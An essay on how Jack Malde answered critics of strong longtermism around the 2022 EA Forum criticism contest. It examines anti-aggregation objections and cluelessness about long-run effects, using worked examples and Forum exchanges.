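# Jack Malde's replies to critics of longtermism during the 2022 Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

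## The contest, Jack Malde and the case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for the stronger view in a 2019 paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and time can do the most good, still dispute this view. Much of their debate takes place on a public website, the Effective Altruism Forum.

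In 2022 the Forum hosted a prize contest for criticism of the movement. Many entrants criticized longtermism, or the priority that longtermists give to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Jack Malde was a natural person to answer them, since he had been explaining and defending strong longtermism on the Forum since early 2021. Three objections from that period challenged his view most strongly. Some critics deny that small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one. Others doubt that anyone can tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad. A third group argues that if existential risk is high and stays high, lowering it today protects much less of the future than longtermists suppose.

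### The contest

*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) opened the competition on 1 June, after a short notice on 25 March. Lizka Vaintrob worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Fin Moorhouse at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Joshua Teperowski Monrad at Effective Giving. The Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the contest. Entrants had until the end of 1 September, and anything they had published since 25 March was eligible.

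The organisers set aside $100,000 in prizes, with $20,000 for each winner, $5,000 for each runner-up and $1,000 for each honourable mention. They could award a further $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course significantly. Thirteen judges assessed the entries, mainly by how far each had changed their minds about something important. At least two people read each entry.

Vaintrob and colleagues asked critics to check whether someone had already answered their argument and, if so, to engage with the answer. Malde had by then published several such answers. The organisers also said that many of the movement's ideas were new and relatively untested, especially in longtermist work, so they were clearly inviting criticism of longtermism.

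The contest drew 341 submissions. The panel awarded $120,000 to 31 of them, and Vaintrob announced the results on 1 October.

### The argument and where the objections strike

Strong longtermism has an axiological version, about which option is best, and a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Both judge options *ex ante*, by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. According to the axiological version, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is one of a small group with the best prospects for the very long run. Greaves and MacAskill concluded that in a first assessment one can often ignore all effects in the next hundred or even thousand years, and consider them only to break ties. Malde called this consequence striking.

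The reasoning has four premises.

1. The future may hold vast numbers of people, so that the expected number of future lives is enormous.
2. Their welfare counts equally. A benefit matters as much in ten thousand years as it does today.
3. Some things people can do now predictably affect how the far future goes.
4. The worth of an option is its expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The value of an outcome in turn comes from adding up benefits and harms across everyone in it.

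If all four hold, the options with the greatest expected value will usually be those that do most for the far future.

Premise 3 needs the most explaining, because one would expect the effects of an act to fade or scatter over time. Greaves and MacAskill call this "washing out", and their answer relies on attractor states, conditions that tend to persist once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest case because it is permanent, so lowering the chance of it this century makes a difference that does not fade. Their other candidates are political institutions that might last indefinitely, the goals of advanced AI, and lasting damage from climate change. The premise gets further support from the near-term focus of most governments and charities, which has probably left the best long-term opportunities, if there are any, unused.

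The argument relies heavily on its first premise. A. Wolff, a contest entrant, reconstructs the comparison in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2022). Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 given to the most effective global health charities saves 0.025 lives, or one life for every $4,000. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10^24. To match the charities, $100 spent on preventing extinction would need to lower its probability by only 0.025 ÷ 10^24, or 2.5 × 10^-26. The paper also uses a far lower estimate of 10^14 lives, under which a billion-dollar programme would match the charities if it cut the probability of extinction by one in 400 million. With so many expected future lives, the conclusion survives almost any doubt about how well an intervention works, provided the intervention still has some expected net benefit. For that reason, critics have challenged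 the argument's structure more than its cost estimates.

One objection to premise 4 is anti-aggregation, the view that adding up benefits across people is wrong, either always or when the individual claims are too unequal. In their paper's abstract, reproduced in a May 2021 Forum post called *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, Greaves and MacAskill claim that their case is robust to different views about aggregation. They also claim that the deontic version plausibly follows even for non-consequentialists, who do not judge acts by their consequences alone. They support this second claim with a "stakes-sensitivity" argument, on which very large stakes override most competing duties. In July, while the contest was running, Heikkinen (2022) disputed that strong longtermism is compatible with anti-aggregative views in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from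 Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre.

Cluelessness threatens premise 3. Here, a person is clueless about an act when they cannot say whether its total consequences are better or worse in expectation than those of an alternative. Philosophers distinguish harmless kinds of cluelessness from troubling ones. The troubling kind does not change how large the future could be, but it leaves us with no reason to think that a given act improves it.

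The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Doubt about this hypothesis is a reason to doubt premise 1 and the part of premise 3 about persistence. If risk does not fall and stay low, humanity probably will not last long, which reduces the expected number of future lives. Averting one catastrophe then mostly leaves people exposed to the next, a result the philosopher David Thorstad drew from a simple model in his contest entry.

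None of these objections depends on denying premise 2, though many newcomers to the subject start there.

### What Malde defended, and what he conceded

Malde posts on the Forum as JackM. His fullest statement on longtermism is *Possible misconceptions about (strong) longtermism*, dated 9 March 2021. An audio edition lists the author as jackmalde, his earlier user name. Malde said he wrote the post to clear up misunderstandings, not to convert anyone. He also said that he was not an authority on the subject and that nobody had checked the text before he published it. The post answers nine complaints about longtermism in turn.

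In several replies, Malde argued that the case for strong longtermism requires less than its critics suppose. When critics objected that nobody can forecast the far future, he replied that longtermists mostly do not have to. A nuclear war could happen tomorrow, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. The only claim about the distant future here is that humanity would be unlikely ever to recover, which Malde thought was weaker than predicting a particular far-off event. He admitted that this reply does not cover every proposal. The case for speeding up progress, for example, depends on guesses about space settlement or about future people capable of much higher welfare.

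He even thought the argument could do without premise 2. Following the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, he allowed that people may be justified in caring more about the next generation than about later ones, much as parents favour their own children. But a distant descendant is no more remote from us than a stranger alive today, so anyone who gives strangers some weight should give distant descendants some weight too, and the discount has to level off quickly. This is a good reply, because even a thousandfold discount changes little when applied to 10^14 lives.

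On moral theory he leaned more on other people. He credited Greaves and MacAskill with three of the nine answers:

- People who reject total utilitarianism, on which a larger happy population is better, may not find extinction astronomically bad. They can still value interventions that raise the average welfare of whoever does live.
- People who give extra weight to the worst off would need to weight them very heavily before present poverty took precedence, and some future people may be worse off than anyone today.
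- People who reject expected value might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or might be averse to risk. Either rule directs them towards avoiding long-term catastrophe.

He deferred completely on the last of these and was unsure that Greaves and MacAskill had treated the question thoroughly enough.

Malde's answer on aggregation is the thinnest of the nine. He imagined a reader uncomfortable with the "naive addition of expected utilities over time". He answered by citing Ord's appeal to Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, and Ord's suggestion that neglecting the future shows a lack of prudence and patience. These points give a non-consequentialist reasons to care about future generations, but they do not show that such a person must let very many small claims outweigh a few large ones. Strong longtermism needs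 something like that principle to put the far future first.

Malde argued that cluelessness is just as much a problem for people who choose charities for their short-term effects, since those charities also have long-term effects. He thought longtermists might face less of it, but he wasn't sure.

Malde had reservations about the paper. He complained that Greaves and MacAskill had left out non-human animals, whose future suffering he thought longtermists might be able to reduce. He admitted feeling uneasy about a doctrine that allows people to ignore present suffering, and he stressed that it applies only at the current margin, while so few people work on the long run. He doubted that longtermists should want the whole world to work on existential risk.

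More than a year before the contest, under the heading "Genuine Issues for Longtermism", he then conceded two objections outright. The first was tractability, which Greaves and MacAskill themselves called the most serious objection to their view. Attractor states help only if people can steer between them with some reliability. For existential risk, Malde wrote, there must be things we can do to reduce the risks, "and not just temporarily", a phrase that anticipates the dispute over the time of perils. He cited Ord for the view that such measures exist and called for more research.

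The other was fanaticism, the worry that the case rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Malde took it from Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who had modelled a future that grows steadily harder to predict. Tarsney found that people who maximise expected value should still be longtermists, but that on some plausible views of the world this depends on very small chances of, for example, large-scale space settlement or a stable future. Malde accepted that someone unwilling to act on such chances might reasonably reject longtermism.

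According to the list of posts under the name JackM, Malde linked to the revised version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper on 21 June 2021. The list has three posts from April 2022, on other subjects, and then nothing until 9 October. So he wrote no post answering the critics while the contest was open to entries, and any answers he gave them at the time were in comments. In the last three months of 2022 he published short summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers, a post on whether effective altruists neglect experts, another against spreading one's donations across causes, and "My favourite motivator for longtermism".

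### The record of his replies

Ten entries are the most likely places to find those comments. The EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page lists the entries with their dates and comment counts.

| Critic | Entry | Date (2022) | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Smith | *How to dissolve moral cluelessness about donating mosquito nets* | 8 June | 25 |
| Red Team 8 | *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* | 7 July | 9 |
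| Nathan Barnard | *An epistemic critique of longtermism* | 10 July | 4 |
| Richard Pettigrew | *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* | 4 August | 12 |
| David Thorstad | *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* | 12 August | 67 |
| Eli Lifland | *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | 14 August | 38 |
| Magnus Vinding | *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* | 23 August | 115 |
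| Pablo Rosado | *A critique of strong longtermism* | 28 August | 11 |
| mm6 | *On the Philosophical Foundations of EA* | 1 September | 10 |
| A. Wolff | *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* | 2 September | 4 |

No reply under Malde's name has turned up in any of these threads. He may still have replied, because stored copies of Forum threads often omit commenters' names, as they do for the four comments on Wolff's entry. The other nine entries drew 291 comments, and only a search of each thread with names attached would settle whether any are his. On 29 July 2022 somebody, possibly Malde, linked to his March 2021 post in a comment on another Forum post, "Longtermism as Effective Altruism", but the copy with the link omits the commenter's name.

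The nearest evidence of how he would have answered therefore comes from before or after the contest. The older material is the March 2021 post and the discussion beneath it, where one unsigned comment is almost certainly his because its writer refers to the post as his own. The newer material is *All of JackM's Comments + Replies*, a page of undated remarks he made years after the contest, including some on cluelessness and some on existential security, a lasting state in which existential risk is very low. Most of these remarks are a paragraph or two written in the middle of a conversation, so where one leaves a gap in the argument, Malde may well have had more to say.

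## Whether benefits to many people can be added up

Strong longtermists put the far future first largely because so many people may live in it. Anti-aggregationists deny that small benefits to so many people add up in this way. In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a technician named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station should free him however many people were watching, and most readers agree. No one person would suffer the viewers' combined disappointment, and Jones suffers far more than any single viewer would.

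The objection has four steps when applied to strong longtermism. A person's "claim" is their moral case for receiving help, which is stronger the more they stand to lose.

1. We ought to meet one person's strong claim before other people's much weaker claims, however many of the weaker claims there are.
2. Spending on the far future improves each future person's prospects only minutely, so each has a very weak claim to it.
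3. The same money could meet much stronger claims of people alive today.
4. We therefore ought to spend it on people alive today, even if future people would gain more in total.

Someone can deny that benefits to different people add up and still think future people matter as much as present people. John Taurek, the philosopher best known for denying that the numbers count, thought that each person matters equally. Concluding from this that more people count for more requires a further premise. Malde's good argument that distant descendants deserve some weight therefore does not show that benefits to them can be added up.

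Anti-aggregationists disagree about whether claims can ever be added up. Full anti-aggregationists compare only the strongest claim on each side, so they struggle to explain why we should save five lives rather than one. Partial anti-aggregationists add up claims that are close enough in strength to the competing claim. On their view, five lives outweigh one life, but no number of headaches does.

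### One patient or ten million people

Suppose a health ministry can either save one patient from certain death or, for the same money, spare each of ten million future people a one-in-a-million risk of death. Assume these people will exist whatever the ministry does. The second option prevents ten deaths in expectation (10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000), so a full aggregationist chooses it.

An anti-aggregationist who judges claims *ex ante* looks at each person's prospects. The patient stands to gain a whole life, while each of the others stands to gain a millionth of one, roughly what a person risks losing on a drive of a few hundred miles. Full and partial anti-aggregationists would both save the patient, even if there were ten billion future people, because a risk that small is not close to certain death.

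Judging *ex post* means asking what happens to people in each possible outcome, so the answer depends on how the risks are related. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the ten million dies is only about one in 22,000, so the ministry can be almost sure that some of them, probably about ten, will lose as much as the patient would. A full anti-aggregationist then sees a tie between equally strong claims, while a partial anti-aggregationist adds up the ten lives and protects the future people.

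Suppose the risk is a single disaster that would kill all ten million. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but in 999,999 cases out of a million the money helps nobody and the patient dies. If we discount each claim by the probability of the outcome in which it arises, every future person's claim shrinks to a millionth of the patient's, and both kinds of anti-aggregationist save the patient.

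| View | Independent risks | One shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Protect the ten million | Protect the ten million |
| *Ex ante*, full anti-aggregation | Save the patient | Save the patient |
| *Ex ante*, partial anti-aggregation | Save the patient | Save the patient |
| *Ex post*, full anti-aggregation | Tie | Save the patient |
| *Ex post*, partial anti-aggregation | Protect the ten million | Save the patient, if we discount claims before adding them |

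The condition in the last cell matters because a partial anti-aggregationist could first add up the ten million equal claims within the disaster and then multiply by its probability. That again gives ten expected lives, which favors the future people. So this version of the objection needs a reason to discount the claims by probability before adding them up.

Extinction resembles the shared disaster, which is why *ex post* judgement gives longtermists less help than the case of independent risks suggests.

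### Heikkinen and Curran

Heikkinen tested strong longtermism against both non-aggregative and partially aggregative views. Contest entrants had several weeks in which to use the July paper.

The most systematic version of the objection appeared in October, after entries had closed, so they could not have used it. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2022) argued that longtermism conflicts with all four anti-aggregative views in the table. According to a Forum *Summary* of the paper, one of her cases, Dose Distribution, offers a choice between saving a man called Bernard and vaccinating a group. Saving Bernard is better *ex ante*, but the two options are equal *ex post*. Curran then models long-term interventions with a different case, Catastrophic Risk, and concludes that future people's claims are too weak on the *ex ante* views and that the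 *ex post* views rule out a large and important class of long-term interventions.

In the later journal version, *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran says that longtermism conflicts with "deontic scepticism about aggregation", meaning scepticism about whether sums of small benefits determine what we ought to do. A person can hold this view and still agree that longtermist work does an astronomical amount of good. The axiological version of strong longtermism could therefore be true even if the deontic version is false.

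The size of the conflict depends partly on how effective longtermist work is. As Wolff observed in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, the doctrine is distinctive in how low it sets the bar for cost-effectiveness. The billion-dollar programme in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison had to cut the probability of extinction by only one in 400 million to match the best health charities. Suppose those charities distribute bed nets that save one in every thousand children who receive them. Each child's claim is then 400,000 times stronger than each future person's. The claims would be equally strong only if the programme cut the probability of extinction by one in a thousand.

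That target is demanding for a billion dollars, but not absurd. A partial anti-aggregationist who grants that future people have claims could accept a programme that met it, because claims of similar strength add up. Anti-aggregation therefore leaves room for some work on existential risk. But it removes one of the main attractions of the longtermist argument, which was that the conclusion holds despite almost any doubt about how well an intervention works.

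### The stakes-sensitivity argument

No reply from Malde on aggregation has turned up from the contest period, and the two most promising threads contain little about it. Wolff's ethics are "broadly consequentialist", so Wolff was not objecting to aggregation, and none of the four comments disputes it. One commenter said that some longtermist work, such as searching waste water for unknown pathogens, is good on a broad range of ethical theories, and Wolff basically agreed. An anti-aggregationist could agree too, since such monitoring protects people alive today, but this is a defence of particular projects, not of giving priority to the far future.

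The other likely thread is in the comments on *On the Philosophical Foundations of EA*. An academic philosopher argued there that every plausible moral theory must answer the same practical questions about doing good. The post's author, mm6, replied that the theories may answer them differently, which is the point in dispute over aggregation. mm6 suggested, without working out the details, that someone might develop a system in which numbers matter to Kantians acting on the duty of beneficence. Such a Kantian would give to charity much as other effective altruists do, but would object to deliberately harming some people to help others.

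Malde comes closest to addressing this question in the unsigned comment, almost certainly his, beneath his March 2021 post. A commenter had objected that Greaves and MacAskill show at most which options are best, which does not settle what people ought to do. Malde replied with Greaves and MacAskill's stakes-sensitivity argument. According to this argument, if strong longtermism is true as a claim about value, it is true by a large margin. Any plausible non-consequentialist theory must be sensitive to how much is at stake, and its verdicts move closer to consequentialist ones as the stakes rise, so non-consequentialists also ought to put the far future first. The commenter accepted that the deontic version, the claim about what people ought to do, follows, but returned to doubting whether expected value is a good way to make complex decisions. Neither discussed whether the stakes add up across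 people.

This is a good argument against many non-consequentialists. People who think lying is wrong usually agree that one should lie to save a million lives, and those who think we may favour our own projects usually agree that we may not do so in an emergency. A theory that ignored the stakes in such cases would be hard to believe.

The examples that make the stakes-sensitivity argument convincing, however, have strong individual claims on the side of the many, since each of the million people would die. A partial anti-aggregationist already accepts that a million lives outweigh a broken promise or a single death. They deny that a million tiny claims do the same, and the examples give them no reason to change their minds. In Scanlon's case, adding viewers raises the total at stake without making it any more acceptable to leave Jones where he is. A longtermist who uses the argument to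 show that non-consequentialists must respond to a total made up of tiny claims has to assume that such totals matter morally, which begs the question against anti-aggregationists. The argument fails at an earlier step against someone who also rejects aggregation about value, since they would not agree that the far-future option is much better.

Malde discussed a related question years later, in an exchange about utilitarianism. Writing as JackM, he said that people sometimes support acts that seem abhorrent from a deontological perspective, which judges acts by duties and constraints, and that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were perhaps the clearest case. David Mathers asked whether people in general supported the bombings or only Americans, and doubted that there was a good utilitarian defence of them. Malde replied "That may be fair", and added that if utilitarian reasoning did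 not justify the bombings, their horror could not count against utilitarianism. Mathers answered that he had not used them as an argument against it. Even if most people did approve of the bombings, they would have the same weakness as the example of the million lives, because their defenders claim that they saved other lives.

### Uncertainty about morality, and a better reply

His later remarks contain another defence, which does not depend on anti-aggregationism being wrong. Malde calls utilitarianism the best moral theory we have, but says he has some moral uncertainty and takes deontological reasoning into account. In a remark about cluelessness that applies equally well here, he said that to ignore far-future effects he would need very low credence in consequentialism, "given the expected vastness of the future". Someone who gives an aggregative theory a 1% chance of being true, and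 weights its verdict accordingly, still counts 1% of an enormous number in favour of the far future.

This argument is more promising than the stakes-sensitivity argument, because few people are certain that aggregation is wrong. But it multiplies what is at stake under each moral theory by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results. That requires a common unit for comparing theories, and it gives most of the influence to whichever theory involves the largest stakes. Malde allowed that people might reasonably worry about fanaticism, and anyone who does has grounds to resist the argument. The EA Forum list of entries includes two on this problem, Calvin Baker's *A dilemma for Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness* and a proposal by the philosopher Michael Plant to settle moral uncertainty by internal bargaining.

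Longtermists have a stronger reply, based on repetition. Suppose the health ministry faces its choice a million times, always with a new patient and the same ten million future people, whose risks are independent. If it saves the patient every time, it saves a million patients. Each decision seems right on its own because it adds only a tiny risk for each future person. But the risks accumulate until each future person is more likely to die than to live, and about 6.3 million of the ten million (63%) die.

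An anti-aggregationist can respond by judging the whole series at once, in which case each future person has a strong claim and the ministry should protect them. But the anti-aggregationist must then explain when decisions should be grouped together. Longtermists could fairly say that neglect of the far future is also a series of decisions that each seem harmless. This argument challenges the *ex ante* views without assuming or proving that small claims always add up.

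*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that anti-aggregationists fail to want each person's well-being separately, and instead treat different people as interchangeable means of satisfying one desire. A full anti-aggregationist who is indifferent between saving one person and saving five would find this objection hard to answer. The objection is weaker against Curran's position, because someone can want every person to do well and still think that the person with the most to lose should be helped first.

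### Whether future people have claims at all

The health ministry's choice was favourable to longtermists in one respect, because the ten million people were going to exist anyway. Preventing extinction mostly affects whether future people exist, and many philosophers doubt that a merely possible person has any claim to be created. In one contest entry, Vinding criticized MacAskill's argument that it is good to make happy people. In another, Lifland argued, as Wolff reports, that reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best near-term work if we ignore future generations. Malde came closest to addressing the issue years later, when he wrote that if humanity goes extinct "we get 0 value from digital minds", which he thought seemed bad, although extinction would also rule out futures in which such minds suffer. He was therefore counting the absence of happy lives as a loss.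 A critic like Vinding would want him to defend that assumption, and he did not do so there.

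## Whether we can know the long-run effects of what we do

Even if benefits to future people add up, longtermists still need a way to tell which acts produce them. According to the cluelessness objection, they have none, because an act's unintended effects are far larger than its intended ones and nobody can tell whether the unintended effects are good or bad on balance.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

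Philosophers often make cluelessness precise by representing a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, one for each reasonable reading of the evidence. One act is better than another if it has the higher expected value on every distribution in the set. If it does better on some and worse on others, the person is clueless about which act is better. Being clueless differs from thinking the acts equally good. If they were equally good, adding a dollar to the benefits of one would make it better, but a clueless person would still be clueless.

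In 2016 Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness about the long-run effects of our actions. One is simple cluelessness, which she illustrates with helping a stranger across the road. This delays the traffic by a few seconds, which may change which children some of the drivers later conceive, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But walking past could just as easily have the same result. Most philosophers think simple cluelessness is harmless. With no evidence either way, it seems reasonable to treat the possibilities as equally likely and let them cancel out.

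We face complex cluelessness when we have some reasons to expect one act's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* notes that treating the possibilities as equally likely is then no longer appealing.

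### The example of bed nets

Bed nets stop children dying of malaria. More children then grow up and have children of their own, though parents tend to have fewer children when fewer die. A larger population means more workers and inventors, but also more carbon emissions. People who live longer and earn more eat more meat, so more farmed animals suffer. Farmland replaces wild habitat, which is good or bad depending on whether wild animals have lives worth living. Economic growth speeds up technology, which could lower existential risk or raise it.

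These side effects matter because the future may be very large. With 10^24 expected future lives, changing the probability of extinction by one in 10^24 matters as much as the one life that a $4,000 donation saves. Suppose that under some reasonable probability distributions the donation lowers the probability of extinction by as much as one in 10^20, and under others it raises it by as much. Its expected long-run effect then ranges from 10,000 lives gained to 10,000 lost, and the child it saved hardly affects the total.

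Someone who insists on a single best guess could choose the middle of that range. The long-run effects would then cancel, and the choice would depend on the benefit of saving the child. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such a guess would be arbitrary. In the comments on Pablo's *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), Halstead argued that a rational person always has sharp probabilities. He added that similar reasoning would make him clueless about his own interests, yet he was not about to wander blindly into the road. Max Daniel replied that our own welfare is much easier to predict, because side effects have only a few decades to affect us and we can usually correct a bad decision, such as taking the wrong job. Someone who saves a drowning child cannot correct anything if the child becomes a dictator. Daniel's reply answers the point about self-interest, but it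 does not show that sharp probabilities are irrational.

### Why charities chosen for near-term benefits have the same problem

Malde claimed in March 2021 that cluelessness is not only a problem for longtermists. The example of bed nets supports this claim, at least for donors who count all consequences equally. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) relies on the "maximality rule", which permits any act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable probability distribution. Under this rule, such a donor may give either to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Mogensen concluded that we have no compelling decision theory that takes both the long run and our uncertainty seriously and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

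Malde also guessed that longtermists might face less cluelessness, and this guess has some support. Jim Buhler commented in the discussion thread for Tremlett's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) that one of the points writers on cluelessness agree on most is that we don't know whether global health donations do more good than harm overall. They disagree more about longtermist causes. Daniel thought that at least some attempts to prevent extinction have positive expected value, though he did not consider this obvious, and he still basically held that view in 2023.

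The argument has two limits. First, Halstead observed that people do not usually justify donations to the Against Malaria Foundation by their long-run effects. A donor who thinks we owe more to people alive today, or who rejects aggregation, can give without knowing how the far future will turn out. Second, there is no reason to be a longtermist just because longtermists and their rivals are equally clueless about long-run effects, if they are.

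### Malde's doubts in June 2021

Greaves and MacAskill revised their paper that month. In *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, Malde reported that they no longer treated washing out as the most serious objection. They now named three weak points: their cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism. He thought this the most useful change in the new version. They also divided the worry about cluelessness into five:

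- **Simple cluelessness:** some effects are impossible to foresee, with no reason to expect them from one act more than another.
- **Conscious unawareness:** we know that there are possibilities we have not thought of.
- **Imprecision:** the evidence may not justify exact probabilities.
- **Arbitrariness:** the numbers in the calculation may be little more than invention.
- **Ambiguity aversion:** people may reasonably avoid options whose probabilities are unclear.

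Greaves and MacAskill argued that none of these defeats strong longtermism, but they were less sure about arbitrariness and called for more research on the numbers.

Malde promised his own thoughts in the comments, so an unsigned comment there on cluelessness is almost certainly his. He mostly agreed with Greaves and MacAskill's paper but found it odd that it addressed simple cluelessness and not complex cluelessness, where a longtermist project's partly foreseeable side effects can leave us unsure whether it does good or harm. Another commenter replied that the paper's other headings cover complex cluelessness, but that Greaves and MacAskill had not said enough about how each project could backfire.

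Malde, or someone whose writing closely resembles his, then admitted that he had not thought enough about the subject. He pointed to the paper's claim that no reasonable set of distributions includes one on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Ruling out such a small benefit presumably means ruling out net harm too, which he thought "slightly extreme". The other commenter warned that people who do not look for ways a project could do harm tend to assume that it cannot. Multiplying by an astronomical number of lives then makes the case for the project look overwhelming. He ended by saying that he was not really sure and needed to read more.

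He concedes more here than at any point in his March post. If harm belongs in the set, the argument fails even with 10^24 future lives, because they multiply the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

### The contest entries

In his contest entry of June 2022, Ben Smith tried to answer the objection by calculation. He imagined a bed-net programme in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that saved 2% of the population. Allowing for smaller families, he expected the population to grow by 1% and emit another 0.12 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Using Ord's estimates of existential risk from climate change and nuclear war, he converted this into an added risk of about one in 150 million. But a healthier and richer country might also be stable enough to mine more lithium for electric cars. He credited the programme with saving 10 million tonnes of emissions in this way, which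 he calculated would lower existential risk by about one in 3.4 million, much more than the added risk.

A flaw in Smith's comparison shows how fragile such results are. The lithium figure is a total for twenty years of mining, while the extra people emit 0.12 million tonnes every year. Over the same twenty years they would emit 2.4 million tonnes, so the nets come out ahead by a factor of four, not eighty. If the extra emissions continued at that rate after the mining ended, they would exceed the savings after about 83 years. Smith also assumed that effects on animals were negligible and left out risks from pandemics and AI. He had spent 10 to 15 hours on the analysis and said he would not use it to direct real money.

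No reply signed by Malde has turned up there or under the other entries on this subject. An unsigned commenter, who may or may not have been Malde, pointed out that the population might grow at first but shrink several generations later, and that Smith had not weighed the growth against the decline. Smith conceded that he had not discussed this much, but he expected the decline to come late, perhaps after the world had stopped adding carbon to the atmosphere, and thought that including it would only have favoured the nets. The commenter answered that climate change is not generally considered an existential risk, and that population matters more for its effects on economic growth and technological stagnation.

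In the last comment of the exchange, Smith said he found it hard to see how population growth in Africa could raise existential risk except through climate change or scarce resources, and asked for suggestions. Buhler's 2026 comment contains one: a larger population slightly accelerates progress, and so could increase the risk from AI. Smith showed that research can replace some cluelessness with ordinary uncertainty, but not that it can settle whether the long-run effects are good or bad overall.

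Wolff distrusted calculations of this kind altogether. In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Wolff compared longtermists to investors who try to beat the market. An investor may have a view on Indian shares and still do better, in expectation, by ignoring it and holding a diversified fund. Likewise, altruists may do more good by avoiding speculative projects that give them no feedback, even when the expected value looks enormous. It can also be unclear whether a project will do good or harm. Technology for deflecting asteroids could save the world, but somebody could also use it to steer an asteroid at an enemy.

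Wolff wanted donors to favour well-supported projects with clear measures of success. This is sensible advice for getting the intended results, but a trial of bed nets can only measure near-term outcomes such as deaths from malaria. It doesn't measure how a larger population affects animals or the development of AI, and these effects should matter to a consequentialist like Wolff.

### Setting aside what we are clueless about

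In September 2025, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offered consequentialists a principled way to ignore such effects. Jesse Clifton explained it less formally in a Forum post, *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025). To choose between nets and wishes under their main proposal:

1. Find a group of beneficiaries for whom you can tell which option is better in total.
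2. Enlarge the group until adding anyone else would leave you clueless.
3. Repeat this for every such group you can form. Prefer an option if it is better for all of them.

In a simplified case, the only such group is the children at risk of malaria and the sick child hoping for a wish. The nets are better for that group, so the donor should buy them.

Malde objected in the comments that bracketing solves the problem by ignoring it. Clifton replied that rejecting the approach was not unreasonable, but he strongly felt that cluelessness about some effects should not cancel our obligations to people we know we can help. Malde answered that ignoring the far future means giving up either consequentialism or impartiality, the latter by caring less about people because they live later. He later asked which of these a defender of bracketing would accept.

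Anthony DiGiovanni, who also co-wrote the paper, granted that bracketing is not orthodox consequentialism, since it gives no weight to effects that may well differ between the options. But he argued that it still evaluates acts only by their consequences, and that it sets some aside for an impartial reason, which is that they do not favour either option. He found this a somewhat compelling reason to act, though weaker than an ordinary moral duty. The exchange ended there. Malde was closer to being right about consequentialism, but DiGiovanni had the stronger argument on impartiality, because bracketing would count people a million years from now if we could tell which act was better for them.

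Bracketing has a practical problem that Malde did not raise. A campaign against eating meat helps farmed animals, but it may also leave more habitat for wild animals whose lives are bad. The campaign is better for a group built up from the farmed animals but worse for one built up from the wild animals, so bracketing gives no answer. Nets raise a similar problem if the people they save eat meat. By August 2026 DiGiovanni himself doubted that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would tell anyone what to do, as he wrote in his comments for Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026).

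### Malde's alternative, and whether his view changed

Malde preferred to look for acts we are not clueless about. He followed Greaves in recommending projects whose intended long-run effects outweigh any plausible unintended ones. His example was spreading concern for digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious), which could make vast future suffering less likely. People might resent being preached at and treat such minds worse, but he thought careful advocates could reduce this risk.

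Clifton pointed out that bracketing assumes that no such projects exist. An anonymous commenter added that unintended effects should dominate by default, and that anyone proposing an exception needs to explain it in much more detail. Malde said he would read the recommended arguments.

His example needs more defence. In another thread, a commenter worried that digital beings with rights would outnumber humans and so disempower them. Malde replied that many people would still call a world full of happy digital beings flourishing. That answers the worry only if the beings are happy, and elsewhere he said it was hard to tell whether we are on course to create minds that flourish or suffer. Advocacy might also encourage people to create more digital beings. The warning he received in 2021 about failing to look for possible harms applies here.

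Malde's view had become firmer since 2021. After September 2025 he said he did not feel clueless about work on digital minds. He had also come to rank extinction risk lower. No statement from 2022 shows when this happened. He still took cluelessness seriously in other cases, and wondered whether we are clueless about the lives of soil animals, which could dominate the effects of many charities. Vasco Grilo replied that there is some evidence about those lives, and that it would be a huge coincidence if the best guess were exactly neutral. Their disagreement is again about whether a best guess is enough.

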